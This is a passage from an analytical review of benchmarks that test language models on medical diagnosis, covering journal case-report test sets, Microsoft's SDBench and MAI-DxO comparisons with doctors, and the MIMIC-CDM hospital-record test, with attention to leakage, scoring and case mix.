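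The high scores on the MSD vignettes need the same scrutiny. Rao and colleagues describe the cases as "canonical". The cases included the test results that the textbook's writers thought relevant, and the scoring gave partial credit. A final diagnosis rate above 90% under these conditions does not show that a model could have reached the diagnosis by choosing the tests itself.

The most useful addition to the 2026 study would be a comparison with doctors, which it was not designed to include. If several doctors worked through the same 29 vignettes under the same scoring rule, their agreement with the answer key would show what failure rate to expect from competent doctors. Options on which the doctors disagreed could then be dropped or given partial credit.

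## Journal case reports turned into test sets

The 2026 study used only 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual. Journals have published tens of thousands of case reports, each about a real patient with a named diagnosis. Many are free in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's online archive, so they are the easiest large source of test cases. But a case report often gives the diagnosis in its title, so someone first has to turn the article into a question.

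### From article to question

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how case reports are turned into a test set. Its benchmark, MedEVM, reveals each patient's findings one at a time to test whether a model waits for enough evidence before naming a diagnosis.

| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Collected from journals and earlier benchmarks | 75,434 |
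| Sorted into history, examination, tests and final diagnosis | 52,147 |
| Complete enough to use | 36,020 |
| Turned into a usable multiple-choice question | 7,472 |
| Passed all later checks | 1,810 |
| Sampled for the final set | 1,050 |

At the completeness stage, Feng and colleagues dropped 6,378 reports with too little patient history and another 8,130 that lacked evidence from the first presentation, the basic work-up or the advanced tests that confirm a diagnosis.

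They deleted the name of the diagnosis, the results of treatment and the follow-up from the remaining 36,020 case reports, since a line like "she improved on steroids" can reveal nearly as much as the name. They then split the text into single findings, about 26 per case in the final set, and kept them in the report's order.

GPT-5.4 generated the wrong answers by proposing 10 to 15 other diagnoses for each case and picking nine. Each of the nine had to share at least three symptoms or signs with the patient's case, and something in the report had to rule it out. For example, sarcoidosis and tuberculosis can both cause cough, weight loss and swollen lymph nodes in the chest, so tuberculosis would qualify as a wrong answer for a sarcoidosis case if the report included a test that excluded it.

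Several strong models then tried the questions, and Feng and colleagues discarded those that the models could answer from superficial cues. Three models each marked the earliest finding that left only one possible diagnosis, and a case was kept only if all three chose the same finding and a fourth model agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a random sample of 200 items and judged 94% accurately annotated. The annotations outside that sample depend on agreement between language models.

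Each of these filters is sensible, but together they select unusual patients who had a full work-up and turned out to have exactly one disease, which strong models could not identify too easily. They exclude patients who had two illnesses at once or whose doctors never settled on a diagnosis.

The format also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 34.2% of the cases right, but it reached the end of 59.8% of them without answering, and those counted as errors. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about 85% of the time.

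### Lighter and heavier processing

In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) changed their reports much less. They took 3,562 reports published between 2012 and 2020 in a single open-access journal and had GPT-4o-mini delete the diagnosis and everything after it. Five of the 35 cleaned reports they read still named the diagnosis. They then ran a second pass, telling the model exactly which words to remove, and a new sample of 35 was clean. A clean sample of this size is still compatible with up to 8% of the reports, or nearly 300, naming the diagnosis.

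A program chose the wrong options from a list of 94,766 diagnosis codes, picking those closest in wording to the right answer whether or not they fit the patient. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, one option was "Goniosynechiae, right eye", a problem inside the eye. GPT-4o chose correctly in 87.9% of cases, and in 76.8% when it saw only the first fifth of the text. Perets and colleagues see this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis, but wrong options that were easy to rule out could produce the same result.

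The free-text test has a more serious problem. It scored answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning. GPT-4o's diagnoses averaged 76.4% similarity to the right answer with the full report and 67.7% with only the first fifth. The deliberately wrong options averaged 68% to 69.5%, so with a fifth of the text, the model's answers scored no higher on average than diagnoses known to be wrong.

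*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGCaReBench, a set of questions about what a doctor should do next when guidelines no longer cover the case. Lee and colleagues kept rarely cited reports from 2023 onward, reasoning that much-cited cases are becoming standard practice, and drew 1,500 of them at random. GPT-5.2 identified what each report added to medicine, such as a new test or treatment, and wrote a question that stops just before that step. Claude Opus 4 then changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses. Eight physicians rated the questions, and the 639 that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 became the benchmark.

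Models answer in their own words, and GPT-5.2 judges whether each answer matches the key. Physicians agreed with 93 of 100 judgments. GPT-5.2 also scored highest of the nine models tested, at 56%. The human checking is far better than in CUPCase, but each answer in the key is still what one team did for one patient. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have other reasonable answers.

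Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *DiagnosisArena*, a deliberately hard test, from 4,175 case reports in ten leading journals. They gave each case twice to GPT-4o and two other models, and dropped it if any attempt succeeded. They also dropped cases for which DeepSeek-R1, in eight attempts, could not settle on a diagnosis at least related to the right one. Further checks by models and physicians left 1,113 cases. OpenAI's o3 named the right diagnosis first in 51.1% of them, and o1 in 31.1%. o1 scored 61.9% when given four options to choose from. These figures don't measure accuracy on journal cases in general, because Zhu and colleagues had removed the easy ones.

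### What editors publish

Editors favor rare, instructive and solved cases over ordinary ones, so hardly any disease appears twice in these test sets. MedEVM has 953 different diagnoses in 1,050 cases, and CUPCase has 3,271 in 3,562, although CUPCase counts two wordings of the same disease separately. Knowing which diseases are common is one of the most useful things a doctor knows, but it is almost no help on these tests. One or two cases are also too few to estimate how often a model would miss a particular disease.

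The mix of specialties varies widely between test sets. The table includes ClinBench, from *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (2026). Liu, Chen and colleagues cut about 40,000 reports to 2,014 questions, partly by excluding reports without medical images.

| Benchmark | Largest groups | Some smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| CUPCase | Oncology 18.4%, infectious diseases 10.0%, neurology 9.9% | Obstetrics and gynecology 4.4%, cardiology 4.3% |
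| OGCaReBench | Internal medicine 44.4%, surgery 26.4% | Neurology 2.7%, oncology 1.9% |
| ClinBench | Gastroenterology and hematology 20.0%, cardiovascular and internal medicine 16.6%, neurosciences 14.5% | Obstetrics and gynecology 4.1%, pediatrics 2.9% |

Oncology makes up almost 20% of one test set and 2% of another. Part of the difference comes from labeling, since an operation for stomach cancer could count as surgery or as oncology, and the rest comes from the choice of journals and filters. The archive behind OGCaReBench has 1,396 reports classed as general medicine, but none of them is among the 639 in the final set. No hospital or town has the same mix of patients as any of these test sets.

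### Writing with the answer in hand

An author who already knows the diagnosis can open a case report with a telling clue. A report of hypersensitivity pneumonitis, a lung disease that bird dust can cause, might begin with "a 58-year-old man who kept pigeons", while his hospital notes might not mention the pigeons until the third day, or at all. Deleting the name of the disease to make a test case still leaves that clue at the start.

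The author also decides the order of the findings, and models are sensitive to it. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A change could be a different diagnosis or a switch between answering and not answering.

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, warn that published reports may contain words that foreshadow the diagnosis. They took 392 reports from the *American Journal of Case Reports* and removed the diagnosis and the authors' discussion of it. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then read each description followed by the words "The final diagnosis is". Hirosawa and colleagues calculated how predictable the model found the true diagnosis, and how predictable it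 found the diagnoses that three older chatbots had suggested for the same patient. Their measure is conditional perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | description, earlier tokens) )

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and N is the number of them in the diagnosis. Low perplexity means the diagnosis is an unsurprising continuation of the text. The median perplexity was 39.9 for the true diagnoses and 133.3 for the wrong ones.

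A diagnosis can be predictable because it fits the patient or because the description uses the same words. To separate these explanations, Hirosawa and colleagues measured what fraction of the words in each diagnosis also appeared in the description. They compared this overlap with perplexity and other measures by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen correct suggestion would score better than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless measure. The probability was 0.666 for perplexity, 0.570 for word overlap and 0.500 for whether the exact phrase appeared in the description. Lower perplexity was still associated with correct diagnoses after they adjusted for overlap, the length of the diagnosis, how common its words were and several other features.

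So the reports give little away by simple repetition. But the adjustment would miss the pigeon clue, since the word "pigeon" doesn't appear in "hypersensitivity pneumonitis". As better checks for future work, Hirosawa and colleagues suggest hiding the revealing words and scoring each diagnosis against a different patient's description. They also can't rule out that Qwen saw some of the reports in training.

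One of their results suggests that the cues are fairly weak. When a list contained a correct diagnosis, that diagnosis had lower perplexity than every wrong one only about a quarter of the time. A larger model might use the same cues better. In 2023, GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first for 54.6% of these patients, a higher share than o3 achieved two years later on DiagnosisArena's filtered cases.

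### Why rewording does not remove leakage

ClinBench's reports come from PubMed Central, and Liu and colleagues mention that at least one medical model, BioMistral, was trained on that archive. They still conclude that the reports were absent from the training data of the models they tested, because two older models predicted the reference text poorly and wrote explanations that overlapped little with it. But Liu and colleagues had rephrased every question, so a search for memorized wording could easily miss a case that was in the training data.

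Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between DiagnosisArena cases from before and after the models' training cut-offs. This result is hard to interpret because they had filtered out cases that GPT-4o solved, which would likely include any it had memorized. The filter may have removed much of the leakage, but it also made any that remained harder to detect.

Researchers often reword published cases so that models are less likely to recognize them. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) rewrote 56 published cases in language closer to a patient's own, partly for this reason. But a model can still recognize an unusual case from its combination of findings.

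The best evidence of this comes from an experiment Lee and colleagues ran for another purpose. They let models consult an archive of 53,617 case reports, including the ones behind the test questions. Although Claude had changed the patients' details, the best search program ranked the original report first for 64% of the questions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 56% to 82% when it received the top five reports, and to 90% when it received the original. A model probably can't remember a report from training as well as it can read one it is given, but the search program could still match most altered cases to their sources, and a model given the source usually answered correctly.

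Much of the rise to 82% probably comes from finding the article that the question was made from, which a doctor with a new patient could not do. Lee and colleagues instead present the rise as showing the value of looking up evidence.

Checking a system's citations doesn't settle whether it has already seen a published case. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, used 50 cases from journals and ten based on hospital patients. They checked every reference the systems gave and found none to the original reports, but ChatGPT-5 Thinking gave no references. They accept that the systems may have seen the reports anyway, and that some exposure can remain even after a case is paraphrased.

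### GPT-6 Sol and the readers of the New England Journal

In September 2026, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested newer models on DiagnosisArena's public multiple-choice cases and on recent Case Challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Challenges are clinicopathological conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, the same kind of case that Microsoft's SDBench presents step by step. Journal readers see each case and vote for one of six diagnoses. Jev, the evaluation's main subject, is a fast, cheap model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to the options it is given.

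| | DiagnosisArena (915 cases) | Case Challenges (34 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Jev | 59.8% | 61.8% |
| Readers' votes for the right answer | – | 31.2% (33 cases) |
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The reader figure is an average over the 33 cases with a closed poll, which drew 273,362 votes in total. Readers chose whether to take part, and nobody knows how many were specialists, students or people without medical training. It is also unknown how long they spent or whether they looked anything up. Readers had the advantage of seeing the scans and photographs, while the models got only the captions.

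The average vote also understates what the readers knew as a group. If 31% choose the right diagnosis and the other 69% split evenly among five wrong ones, each wrong option gets about 14%, so the right one is the most popular by a wide margin. A comparison with the most popular answer in each poll might therefore look quite different, but Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho do not report one. With only 34 cases, the estimate of GPT-6 Sol's accuracy is also imprecise, however many readers voted. It got 28 right, with a confidence interval from 67% to 92%.

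The poll is good evidence that these cases are hard for the journal's readers and that GPT-6 Sol does far better than a typical voter. It doesn't show that the model beats a doctor who is responsible for the patient. Most of the cases also appeared before GPT-6 Sol's training cut-off of April 2026, and their final diagnoses are online.

ClinBench includes a smaller human comparison in which the doctors' backgrounds are known. Liu and colleagues recruited experienced physicians in five specialties from a hospital in Shenzhen, and each answered questions from their own field and one other. They scored 72% to 90% in their own fields, where GPT-5 scored 45% to 52%, but only 12% to 28% outside them. The lowest score, in dentistry, is about what guessing would give. The doctors could consult medical literature, so some may have seen the source reports. The gap may still partly explain the low poll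 average, since most voters are probably looking at a case from outside their specialty.

### What journal cases are good for

Published cases are the best test material for some purposes. One set can cover nearly a thousand diseases, whereas an equal number of cases from consecutive hospital admissions would repeat the same few dozen. The diagnoses are also unusually reliable. Every MedEVM case had to include advanced confirmatory evidence, which hospital discharge codes don't guarantee. Because the reports are public and anonymous, other researchers can inspect the questions, find mistakes in the answer key and rerun the test on a new model.

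Test sets made from case reports also match a real situation in which doctors seek help. Lee and colleagues interviewed ten US physicians, who said they turn to case reports and colleagues when a patient falls outside the guidelines. Doctors in surgery, internal medicine and oncology do so often, and those in emergency medicine rarely. For a doctor stuck on an unusual case, a benchmark of unusual cases is a fair guide to which model to ask.

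These sets are hardest to replace for rare diseases. Medical students found 129 ClinBench cases of diseases listed in official rare-disease catalogs, and GPT-5 got 36% of them right, compared with about 52% of the rest. Wang and colleagues used the cases of 28 patients with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage, and 28 with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a very common lung condition. Most hospitals would need many years to see 28 patients with relapsing polychondritis. The four Chinese models identified COPD in 82% to 93% of cases, both from the history alone and after the test results. DeepSeek-V3 identified relapsing polychondritis in 32% of cases from the history alone and 71% after the test results, and Doubao 1.5 rose from 36% to 79%.

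## New England Journal cases played step by step: Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Wang and colleagues gave the Chinese models each patient's history first and the test results afterwards, whether or not the models would have ordered those tests. A doctor has to choose what to ask and which tests to order. In 2025, Microsoft built a benchmark that tests how well AI makes those choices, using well-known teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

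The cases come from the *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a series of clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed since the 1920s. The hospital's doctors began holding these conferences as teaching exercises in the early twentieth century.

In a 1959 paper, Ledley and Lusted described diagnosis as a matter of logic, probability and value judgments, and said a computer could help with all three. Cases that doctors found hard were a natural test for programs meant to reason like doctors. Some early programs also chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, including one that Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett described in 1968. Experts had to supply the probability of each finding in each disease, which was so much work that few hospitals adopted these programs.

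Language models don't need those tables, but researchers who tested them on CPCs mostly gave them the whole written case at once. OpenAI's o1, for example, included the right diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 cases, according to epocrates. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) object that presenting the whole case assumes perfect information, and they propose the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) as an alternative.

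### How a case is played

SDBench has 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumor. The player, a doctor or a model, starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, shadows on his scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The player can then ask about the history or examination, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

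A language model called the Gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It has the full article, including the diagnosis. Under rules that physicians devised, it gives only what a real question or test would reveal, does not interpret results, and refuses vague requests. A player who wants a blood count has to order it by name, because "blood work" is too vague.

Players often asked for information that the article does not contain. In early trials, the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which gave players a clue, because if the article has no brain scan, the disease is probably not in the brain. Nori and colleagues therefore changed the instructions so that the Gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the rest of the case, and the player cannot tell that it is invented. Physicians reviewed 508 answers, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems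 and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

A second model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A 5 means the same diagnosis or a more specific version. A 4 means the right disease with a detail missing or slightly wrong, where treatment would stay much the same. A 3 means the right general category with a serious error, such as the wrong cause. Lower scores are for diagnoses that would mislead the patient's doctors. Only 4 and 5 count as correct. This standard is more clinical than the all-or-nothing rule for the MSD Manual vignettes because it depends on what would happen to the patient.

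The Judge is OpenAI's o3, which is also the model behind Microsoft's best results in 2025, so it might give higher scores to answers phrased like its own. But Microsoft's physicians graded 112 answers, half from the AI system and half from human players, and disagreed with the Judge on only five. In four of these, they thought the Judge had been too strict.

SDBench also adds up what each player spends. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. The totals are rough, but they discourage players from ordering every test.

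### Five roles for one model

Microsoft built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, to work through these cases. It is a set of instructions that makes an existing model play five doctors who discuss the patient.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
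| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After the discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one version, it also receives an estimate of the cost so far and can cancel tests. In the most expensive version, several panels work separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

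Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who became intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. With only a short basic prompt, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered tests including a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO version cost $795. In its first round, the Dr. Hypothesis role used the timing to raise the possibility of exposure to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, which the body makes from the alcohol in some sanitizers.

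凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a similar example from the later version of the study. A patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve damage and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's stomach bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

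The researchers picked these cases, so the examples show how the panel can help but not how often it does. The first case also depends on an honest answer. The Gatekeeper answered from an article that already contained the facts, but a patient who has been secretly drinking hand sanitizer may well deny it.

### The 2025 results

The models played all 304 cases. The doctors played only the 56 newest ones.

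| Player | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), led with the result in the last row, that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. But o3 with a basic prompt was already almost four times as accurate as the doctors. Using a single panel with no budget limit added 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the gain from using several panels was.

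The panel's clearest benefit for o3 was lower cost, which fell on average by 40% with no budget limit and by about 70% with one. Weaker models gained more in accuracy than o3 did, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to consider too few diseases and so never order the test that would reveal the right one. Having to keep a ranked list of possible diseases and argue against it would help them avoid this mistake.

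### What the doctors were allowed to use

Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, all in the United States or Britain. They had a median of 12 years' experience. They communicated with the same Gatekeeper by text chat, completed an average of 36 cases each, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. The best-scoring doctor got 41% of cases right.

The doctors had to work without search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues banned web searches because a doctor could have found the original article. That is a good reason, but it does not apply to textbooks, and the doctors could not ask a colleague either.

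Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticize these restrictions because books, imaging resources and colleagues are basic to how doctors work. They also argue that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis. The number of doctors seems to matter less than the rules and the choice of generalists. The 21 doctors gave 764 diagnoses between them, and another 21 generalists working under the same rules would very probably have finished far behind o3 too.

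The version *Science* published on October 22, 2026 tests part of this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the doctors' scores both with and without textbooks and online references. It also reports a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
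| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, references allowed | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described MAI-DxO as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, whereas the 2025 claim was more than four times as accurate. MAI-DxO's score barely changed between the two claims, and nearly all of the difference comes from what the doctors were allowed to read.

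Carvalho and colleagues were right that the ban lowered the doctors' scores. Access to references raised the average by 14 points, a large gain from a starting score of 22%, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. If any of the doctors found the journal's own article while looking things up, the true benefit of references would be smaller.

The newer study also supports the view that most of the system's performance comes from the underlying model. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, among others, and got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, attributes much of the improvement to stronger base models and some further gain to the panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's extra benefit was limited in emergency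 cases. The panel still saved money on the journal cases, where a cost-saving version scored 81% for less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

The generalist doctors' score of 47% on the emergency cases seems suspiciously low if these are fairly typical patients. Some of their errors may come from working alone through a text box, or from having to match a recorded diagnosis more closely than they would need to in an emergency department. The model worked under the same conditions, but text is its usual input.

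### Were the newest cases new to the models?

In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues hid the 56 newest cases, published in 2024 and 2025, from the development team until the design was final. Hiding the cases guarded against the team adjusting the panel's instructions to suit them, and using recent ones reduced the chance that the models had read the articles during training.

The check for the first problem is convincing. MAI-DxO did about as well on the hidden cases as on the other 248. It got 83.9% right in one test on the hidden cases, while the version without a budget limit got 81.9% right on the full set. Both the panel and the models with a basic prompt tended to do slightly better on the hidden cases.

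The evidence that the newer cases were absent from the models' training data is weaker. A caption in the preprint describes these cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but according to the main text, only a majority of them date from after the models' training cut-offs. The rest could have been in the training data. The doctors were banned from searching because they might find the cases online, so the journal's paywall may have kept some articles out of the training data, but not reliably.

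The hidden set is also small. For 47 correct answers out of 56 (83.9%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%. The comparison could easily have missed a five-point boost from memory on the older cases, especially if the newer cases were a little easier. Still, the result makes it unlikely that MAI-DxO owes most of its score to remembered articles.

Later models such as GPT-5.5 need a new check because they were trained after o3, so more of the 56 cases may have been in their training data. A better method is to run each case as soon as it is published. Nori and colleagues did this once, on June 26, 2025, and MAI-DxO solved the case that the journal had published that day.

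### When the Gatekeeper invents the evidence

The transcript of that case labels every answer as real or synthetic. Neither the doctors nor the models could see these labels while working on the case. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Scans have shown thickened tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions and ordered six tests. Of the 21 answers, nine are labeled real and 12 synthetic, although some of the synthetic ones repeat real details.

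After the questions, the panel's top diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can thicken tissue in these places. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which abnormal immune cells build up in tissues. The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4, and the Gatekeeper invented a normal result. The panel then moved Erdheim-Chester to first and IgG4-related disease to third.

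The panel then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation common in Erdheim-Chester disease. The synthetic biopsy result described cells typical of the disease, and the synthetic X-rays showed the typical bone hardening in both legs. The mutation result, the only real one of the three, was positive and would have been strong evidence on its own.

A real patient's results might have been less helpful. For example, people with IgG4-related disease can have normal IgG4 levels in their blood, and people with other diseases can have high levels. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, and any results it invents must be consistent with the case, so they will usually point toward the right answer or at least not away from it. The physicians who reviewed its answers were looking for hints and premature disclosures. They could have approved each result and still missed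 that the results as a whole were too reliable.

This probably makes the benchmark easier for everyone, especially for players who order many tests. It could also explain part of the link that Nori and colleagues found between spending and accuracy, which they take as evidence that gathering information is crucial even for the best models. Researchers could check by having the Gatekeeper return misleading results about as often as each real test does and measuring how much the scores fall.

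### No healthy patients

None of the patients in the 304 journal cases is healthy or has a benign complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and say they therefore could not measure false positives or tell whether the gains extend to everyday conditions.

A 30-year-old woman who sees her family doctor with swollen neck glands and a week of tiredness most likely has a viral infection. A sensible doctor might ask her to come back in a few weeks if the glands are still swollen. SDBench doesn't offer that option. The player can only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, and "nothing serious" is never the right diagnosis. A system that sent every such patient for a biopsy would look thorough on these cases, but in the general population, where few people with these symptoms have a serious disease, most of its alarms would be false.

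The cost estimate is only a partial safeguard because it includes the price of the biopsy but not the bleeding, pain or weeks of worry. Nori and colleagues list risk, discomfort and waiting times among the factors a practical system would have to consider. The case mix may also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Generalists mostly see patients for whom the ordinary explanation is correct, and a habit of trying that explanation first would lower their scores on these cases.

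The emergency cases in the newer study are closer to a normal mix of patients, but perhaps not much closer. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, describes them as data on emergency admissions to US hospitals. They are probably the same as the second set of cases that Nori, Daswani and colleagues list on the project's web page, *SDBench*, which comes from de-identified hospital records that resemble discharge summaries. If so, the set leaves out patients whom the emergency department examined and sent home, who are needed to count false alarms.

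### Generalists, specialists and real patients

In practice, a generalist would refer most of the patients in the journal cases to a specialist. Nori and colleagues accept this, calling it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The 2026 study still includes no specialists or teams, as EconoTimes points out.

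The published cases allow a comparison with specialists. In most of them, the invited expert commits to a diagnosis before hearing the answer, and the Judge could score these diagnoses by the same rubric. The experts would have an advantage because they received the full case and had time to prepare. Their score would still measure how accurately a well-chosen specialist diagnoses these patients, which the generalists' 36% does not.

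Nori and colleagues reply that their results suggest possible gains in accuracy, especially for clinicians in remote or poorly resourced places, who may have nobody to refer a patient to. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. A lone generalist is the right comparison for a doctor with no specialist within reach. But such a doctor may be unable to get a scan-guided biopsy or a mutation test, which MAI-DxO used to confirm Erdheim-Chester disease. SDBench lets every participant order any test. A version restricted to the tests that a small rural hospital can do would test this argument more fairly.

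Other researchers can now try such variations, because Microsoft has released the benchmark's code. The journal's cases require a license, and the hospital records require training and a data agreement, but anyone can use five invented cases for free.

Microsoft is also preparing a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. EconoTimes describes the study as planned, with no start date, but 박 reports that it has begun. If the study includes people with minor complaints, it could give the first estimate of how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm. The researchers would have to follow patients long enough to learn what was wrong with them, because a disagreement between MAI-DxO and a doctor does not show which was mistaken.

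## Diagnosis from hospital records: MIMIC-CDM and MIRA

Many tests of medical AI have already used patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Microsoft is preparing its prospective study. The records are in MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology manages. It covers almost 300,000 people who came to the hospital between 2008 and 2019, including many who never needed intensive care. The records contain no names, and their dates have been shifted. Researchers can use them after completing a training course and signing an agreement on handling the data.

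For each hospital stay, the database holds laboratory results, scan reports, procedures, diagnosis codes and a discharge summary, which a doctor writes when the patient leaves. Because these records weren't written as test cases, researchers have to find the diagnosis and hide it before testing a model.

### From 300,000 patients to 2,400 cases

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a test called MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making") from the records of patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four common conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the large bowel) or pancreatitis. Standard medical tests can usually distinguish them.

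Hager and colleagues searched the diagnosis codes, then checked the discharge summaries by hand and kept only patients whose first discharge diagnosis was one of the four conditions. They dropped anyone with two of them, and anyone whose history already named the disease, since most of these patients had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They also dropped patients with no recorded physical examination, laboratory test or abdominal scan. This left 957 patients with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis.

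MIMIC-CDM includes only the "findings" part of each scan report, because the radiologist's conclusions often name the disease. Any other mention of the disease is blanked out. Some reports still nearly give away the diagnosis. In 791 of the 957 radiology reports for appendicitis, the radiologist describes the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. This is realistic, since an emergency doctor would receive the same report, but in those cases the radiologist has already done the hardest part of the diagnosis.

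### Asking for the tests

The model starts with the history of present illness, which is the doctor's account of what the patient reported. It writes out its reasoning, then either requests a physical examination, laboratory test or scan, or gives a diagnosis and treatment plan. It receives all the physical examination findings together, but has to request tests and scans by name, such as "complete blood count" or "abdominal ultrasound". A program looks up the result in the patient's record. If the hospital never did that test, the program reports this and prompts the model to make another request. In a second version of the evaluation, the model gets all the relevant information at once.

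All five models were 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. Three were general models (Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM), and two were adapted for medicine (Clinical Camel and Meditron). MIMIC's terms did not allow researchers to send records to outside servers, which ruled out ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM models. The researchers had also repeatedly requested access to the Med-PaLM models without success.

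The models that Hager and colleagues describe as state of the art were so only among those a hospital could run on its own computers. The rule that protected patients' privacy kept the strongest models of the time out of the test. Hager and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 58.4% for Llama 2.

| Model | Given all the information | Requesting its own tests |
|---|---|---|
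| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

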